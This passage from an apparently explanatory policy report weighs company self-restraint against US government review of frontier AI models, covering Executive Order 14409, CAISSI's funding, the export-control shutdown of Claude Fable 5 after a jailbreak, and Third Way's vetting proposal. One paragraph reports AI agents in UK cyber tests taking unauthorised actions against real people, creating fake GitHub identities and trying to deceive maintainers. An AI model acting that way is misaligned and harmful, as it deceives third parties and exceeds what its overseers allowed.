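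The list also leaves out pauses that should have happened and didn't. If a company's staff wanted to stop a training run and their managers refused, outsiders would probably never hear about it. The seven known acts of restraint could therefore be most of the cases that called for restraint or only a small fraction of them.

The stronger criticism is that companies can withdraw their own limits. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be safe, but Zvi Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find this out in time, or why he would then stop. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not. Amodei says the company has "surely" made many mistakes, but he thinks its record supports its strategy.

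Existing law may not hold companies to all of their promises. California can fine a developer for violating its own published framework. But Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the California law, and says it deals with the law's requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the state may be unable to enforce promises made only in that policy. thezvi sees the two documents as a warning that a company can write one version for regulators and another to guide its real decisions. He expects the same problem with mandatory risk reports, which a company could fill with harmless material unless someone has the power to reject them.

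### Pressure from shareholders

Since 19 November Anthropic has also had public shareholders. Its listing raised $81 billion, the most any listing has raised. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. David Hsu, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology could outpace safety.

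The prospectus gives other reasons to doubt that long pauses will be easy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads it as saying that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have its AI improve its successors, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. That plan is hard to combine with a long wait before each new model may assist research. Anthropic has also committed about $800 billion to computing power and had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it will need much more money from customers or investors.

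However, thezvi expects the founders to keep control through a special class of shares, which would prevent shareholders from voting for more speed. Together with the employees, the founders can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to protect the company's mission. This would leave the founders free to resist market pressure, but outsiders who want more caution would have no more power over them than shareholders do.

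Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. This is weak evidence that investors like safety, because the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy them. Investors had also known about a delay since October. They might react very differently to a pause announced without warning and with no end date. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical pause that costs Anthropic $2 billion of its value every day, and predicts that the company would choose the cheapest repair that let it carry on.

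Anthropic must decide in January whether to extend the delay, and WPXI reports that it will do so if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei has not published a measure of how secure the weights must be, or how well aligned the models must be, before training starts. Without one, outsiders will have no way to judge whether Anthropic is right to be satisfied when it ends the delay.

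## Whether governments could decide better

Companies can rewrite their own limits, but a government would not necessarily set better ones. Whoever decides how much risk the public should bear needs to know enough about the models, act in time, be independent of the people who profit, treat similar cases alike, and be accountable to the people at risk. The US government is the natural one to judge by these criteria, because most leading developers are American and because in 2026 it began reviewing their models and forced two of them offline.

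### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review in four steps:

1. Several agencies, including the NSA, develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and choose a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. If the NSA's director decides that it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
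3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing of new models. An earlier draft would have given officials up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off a first signing because he did not want to slow innovation, CBS News reports.

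The order sets a threshold for which models officials examine, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk for releasing them. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens could fall below it. And because the 30 days come before a release, a company does not have to submit a research model that it never releases.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the review could miss dangers if major developers don't take part or 30 days is too short. The order provides no new money, so the agencies must fund this work from their existing budgets.

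### The unpublished framework

Officials turned the order into a detailed framework and presented it to a few companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute also tests American models.

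People familiar with the August meeting have revealed some details, and Nolan (2026) collected their accounts in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

| Question | Published order | Press reports about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Models above a classified threshold for cyber ability | Closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and a national security risk; neither term has a clear definition |
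| When does the review happen? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | When the model is close to ready for launch |
| Who is in charge? | The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered | Officials from several parts of the administration run the review |
| Who can use the model meanwhile? | The government, under security and confidentiality conditions | People with logged access to a high-security environment; the company's own staff face limits |
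| Who learns the result? | Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" | Nobody has to publish the result or say which companies took part |

The framework apparently does not cover open-weight models. This lets an American company avoid review by publishing its weights, which, unlike other kinds of release, cannot be undone. Chinese developers would probably ignore a voluntary American review even if it covered their models.

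Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew them could train its model to stay just below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn what the NSA is able to detect. But these reasons don't justify hiding the kinds of danger officials look for or what they do when they find one.

The NSA probably knows more about hostile hackers than any AI company does, and it does not share in a developer's profits, but it is not a neutral judge. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, so the people judging a model's danger work for a government that also wants to use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides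 which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

The US government has not been more consistent than the companies either. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The order lasted less than 15 months, about half as long as Anthropic's pledge to pause.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's civilian AI tester. Under its official mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The mandate gives it no power to demand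 a model, inspect a company or stop a release.

CAISI was able to assess GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, without permission because anyone can download its weights. It can test an unreleased American model only if the developer voluntarily gives it access.

Under the mandate, CAISI is also the industry's main contact in government and must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Those jobs are reasonable for a trade office but would be awkward for a regulator. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

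The centre is also short of money. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist research organisation Third Way (Sexton, 2026), puts its budget at $15 million, while the Associated Press gives $10 million. There is no official public figure for its staff. If each specialist cost an illustrative $500,000 a year, including equipment and computing time, $15 million would pay for 30 people. If three developers submitted models in the same month, each would get ten specialists. Anthropic alone is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security.

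Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year, which would pay for 200 specialists at the same cost per person. CAISSI would still have to compete for them with companies that can offer shares and far higher salaries.

### The export controls on Fable

Trump's Commerce Department took an AI model offline ten days after he signed an order that created no power to license models. On 12 June, the department's export-control bureau cited national security in telling Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and to the more capable Mythos 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

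The order was based on export law, which lets officials require a licence before sensitive technology leaves the United States or is given to a foreigner inside the country, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to a press release (EIN Presswire, 2026, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*).

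Sexton traces the crackdown to a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that another company found and reported to officials who had taken no part in the government's earlier evaluations. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that talks with Amazon's chief executive triggered the crackdown. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops competing models.

The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. Access began to return on 1 July, about 19 days after the shutdown began. Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. But Sexton complains that the administration never explained its decision or said what had made the model safe.

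The episode is good evidence that the US government can act quickly. It cut off customers worldwide from a leading model with one order and no new law. A company worried about falling behind its rivals might have kept the model available while it worked on a fix.

There is also good evidence that the government acted arbitrarily. It had no public threshold for how serious a jailbreak must be, and Anthropic could not have known in advance what would make it lose access to its market. Sexton says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but that the government treated it very differently, and he asks whether officials were predisposed to punish Anthropic after its relationship with the Defense Department broke down. His evidence for the similarity is a software company's comparison of how well the two models write code, which is a poor measure of how dangerous they were. Still, officials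 did not publish their reasons, which could have answered the suspicion.

The government also restrained OpenAI. According to Sobhan, it asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners. That weakens the charge of favouritism, though OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order. After Fable, a company might reasonably doubt that it could refuse such a request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

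Export controls were also a poor fit for the danger, because a jailbreak is as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one in Minsk. Anthropic shut Fable down worldwide because it could not verify its users' nationalities. If it had been able to, it could have obeyed the order and still left Fable available to every American, including criminals.

Outsiders can't tell whether the 18-day shutdown was a mistake. It may have been justified if the jailbreak let ordinary users carry out serious cyberattacks. But if similar jailbreaks worked on every leading model, customers lost a useful product for almost no gain in safety.

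### Third Way's proposal

Sexton says that a government veto over AI models is "already the status quo", because the White House can stop a release whenever it chooses. He wants to replace this discretion with mandatory vetting under fixed rules.

Every developer would need an independent evaluation before releasing a frontier model in the United States, and a model that failed could not go on sale. Evaluators would consult the intelligence agencies but disclose as much of their work as practical. Companies that defend critical infrastructure would get access before the general public. A decision to block a model would expire after a set time and be as reversible as possible. Evaluators would keep checking models after release.

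Sexton leaves open whether CAISSI or independent verification organisations should do the vetting. CAISSI could use classified information more easily, but a White House that controlled it could interfere with its decisions. He also points out that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

Such rules would answer much of the Cato Institute's complaint about unchecked discretion, but if Congress created a vetting process and left export controls as they are, the president could use either one. To prevent that, Congress would have to rule out the other powers, as the FRONTIER Act would for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Sexton also wants evaluators to decide whether a model is "safe to release" but does not say how much risk that allows.

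### Whether government can keep models secret

A reviewer that examines the most dangerous models before release also becomes a target for spies. Hackers have already broken into several of the agencies with duties under the June order.

| Agency | Known breach | Job under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Chinese hackers took about 22 million records, which came to light in 2015 | Expands the hiring of cyber specialists |
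| NSA | A group called the Shadow Brokers published its hacking tools in 2016 and 2017 | Helps to develop the classified test; its director decides which models are covered |
| Department of Homeland Security | Russian intelligence got in during 2020 through an update to SolarWinds software, which it also used against other agencies | Helps to design the framework, through CISA |
| Treasury | Chinese state hackers took unclassified documents in 2024 after compromising a software supplier | Leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws |

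The Shadow Brokers case most resembles a theft of model weights. The NSA had built its tools in secret and could not recall them once they were public. North Korean hackers then used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. The Treasury breach is a weaker guide, since the government protects its classified systems much better than its office computers.

The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems that collect details of models and cyber threats could attract attackers. The clearinghouse may be the most attractive target, because attackers could use its list of unfixed flaws to break into other systems.

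The government does not always need its own copy of a model. Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance each year of having its model's weights stolen, and a copy in a federal building would have the same chance. With both copies, the yearly chance of theft rises to almost 10 per cent. If officials instead test the model on the company's computers, through an interface that does not let them copy the weights, this adds much less risk. It is not publicly known which method the framework uses.

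Government testers can also lose control of a model. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake identities on the software site GitHub and tried to deceive people who maintain programs there. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. These incidents were much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but they followed a similar decision to test a model at full strength without containing it tightly enough.

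### What Congress can do from January

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but even if all 56 of their senators supported a bill, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. The president would probably veto any bill that sets a strict limit. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

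The administration is still following that approach. On 3 December its officials met the companies that had signed the White House Accord and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team and an outside auditor. By 31 January the companies should have minimum standards for their controls, and each "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance. These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the Accord still has no legal force. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around 1 February, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

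The president may be reluctant to sign a bill like Third Way's, because he can already stop a model without giving reasons and the bill would limit his power. He might accept it in return for something the industry wants, such as a single federal law that overrides state laws. But many Democrats want states to remain free to go further, so including that could lose the bill some of the 56 votes.

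Congress could do some things without a comprehensive law. It could increase CAISSI's budget through the annual spending bills, which a president is unlikely to veto over $85 million. The new committee chairs could also summon officials and ask why they restricted Fable, what the secret framework covers and how many companies have used it. Public answers would make the executive branch more accountable even if no AI bill passed. States can act too, as California did when it sued OpenAI.

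### What would improve the government's judgement

A published threshold would help most with consistency. If the Commerce Department had announced in May which abilities a jailbreak must unlock to justify a suspension, Anthropic could have tested Fable against that standard before release, and officials would have had to apply the same standard to GPT-5.5. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish similar criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and officials could otherwise give it to their friends.

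Time limits need to be short to make a difference. Under ARI's plan, officials would have had to go to court by 15 June to keep Fable offline. The FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional order to last 45 days before an ordinary court challenge, so the whole 18-day suspension could have passed without such a challenge. A fast-growing company can lose many customers in that time. After the order, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

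An appeal is useful only if the judge can see the evidence. Some of it may be classified, but courts already examine secret material in private in other national security cases. Without repeating the tests, judges could check whether officials had applied the published threshold, whether they had relied on more than a competitor's tip, and whether a narrower order would have been enough.

The government could get technical help faster than it could hire experts. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards officials use to judge models. These centres already have specialists and secure buildings, and restrictions on outside work mean they don't depend on AI companies for money. Because the government funds them, they would be better at resisting pressure from a developer than from the Defense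 Department. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

A narrow mandate would protect free expression and let a small staff concentrate on the worst dangers. The June order's focus on cyberattacks is too narrow, because it leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. A law could cover both and still bar officials from considering a model's political opinions or whether its developer cooperates in other matters. Officials would have no authority over dangers the law did not list, so Congress would need to review the list regularly or allow a brief emergency order while it decided whether to extend the list.
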